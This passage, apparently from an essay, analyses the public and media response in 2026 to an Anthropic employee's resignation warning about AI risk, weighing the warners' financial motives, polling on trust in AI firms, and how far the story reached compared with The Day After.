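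Coxon answered that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. That is a fairly good answer for him, despite his OpenAI shares, but it doesn't apply to the colleagues who backed him and kept their jobs. Thomas wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of everyone surviving. Zeteo fairly asked whether he and his colleagues would still do so once the share sale had made them rich. Axios' journalists replied instead that they had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months, and that those people had sounded increasingly frightened in private.

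The warnings would have been a strange marketing stunt, since Hubinger told potential customers and investors that his employer had no plan for its most serious problem. Only 26% in the Politico poll thought they were one. The public doesn't seem to have rewarded the companies either, since 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slow development down.

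A better version of the objection doesn't assume that anyone is lying. Coxon wrote that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei agreed about the danger but wrote in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In paddo's reading, Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing, and doing so let him keep control. A sincere warning can still be good for business if listeners conclude that the worried company is the one to trust. The test is which binding rules a company supports when they would cost it money, and television interviews reveal little about that.

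### A shared headline

The case suggests that shared public attention is still possible in fragmented media. Only about one American adult in ten regularly gets news on X, yet within two days the story had appeared in both the Daily Wire and Common Dreams, whose readers agree on very little. In the Politico poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, so concern was not confined to one party. As we would expect from Webster and Ksiazek's finding that audiences overlap heavily, a story can still reach most people if enough large outlets pick it up.

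The number of people the thread reached is unknown. Pew asked Americans whether they had heard the midterm results, and 90% said they had. A pollster could have asked the same about Coxon in September for very little money, and the answer would have been a better measure of the thread's reach than all the view counts.

The content people had in common was also limited. At least 80 million people watched *The Day After* for about two hours, all seeing the same scenes in the same order. That is 9.6 billion viewer-minutes, about 340 times the maximum possible for Coxon's first post. In September 2026, people saw the same headline but then read about a whistleblower's shares, a senator's reaction or the hypocrisy of AI companies, depending on where they were. Few of these stories explained why a machine would kill anyone.

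They also gave readers little to do. Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, complained that Coxon had not answered the most essential question, what the public was supposed to do about it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he was mainly addressing people in the industry, whom he asked to rethink their work. Campaigners could have supplied the missing step, but they had even less time than the climate organisations that were late with their pages for *The Day After Tomorrow*. By the first morning, Coxon's first post already had about half the views it would have by September 13, so a page that went up a week later would have missed nearly everyone.
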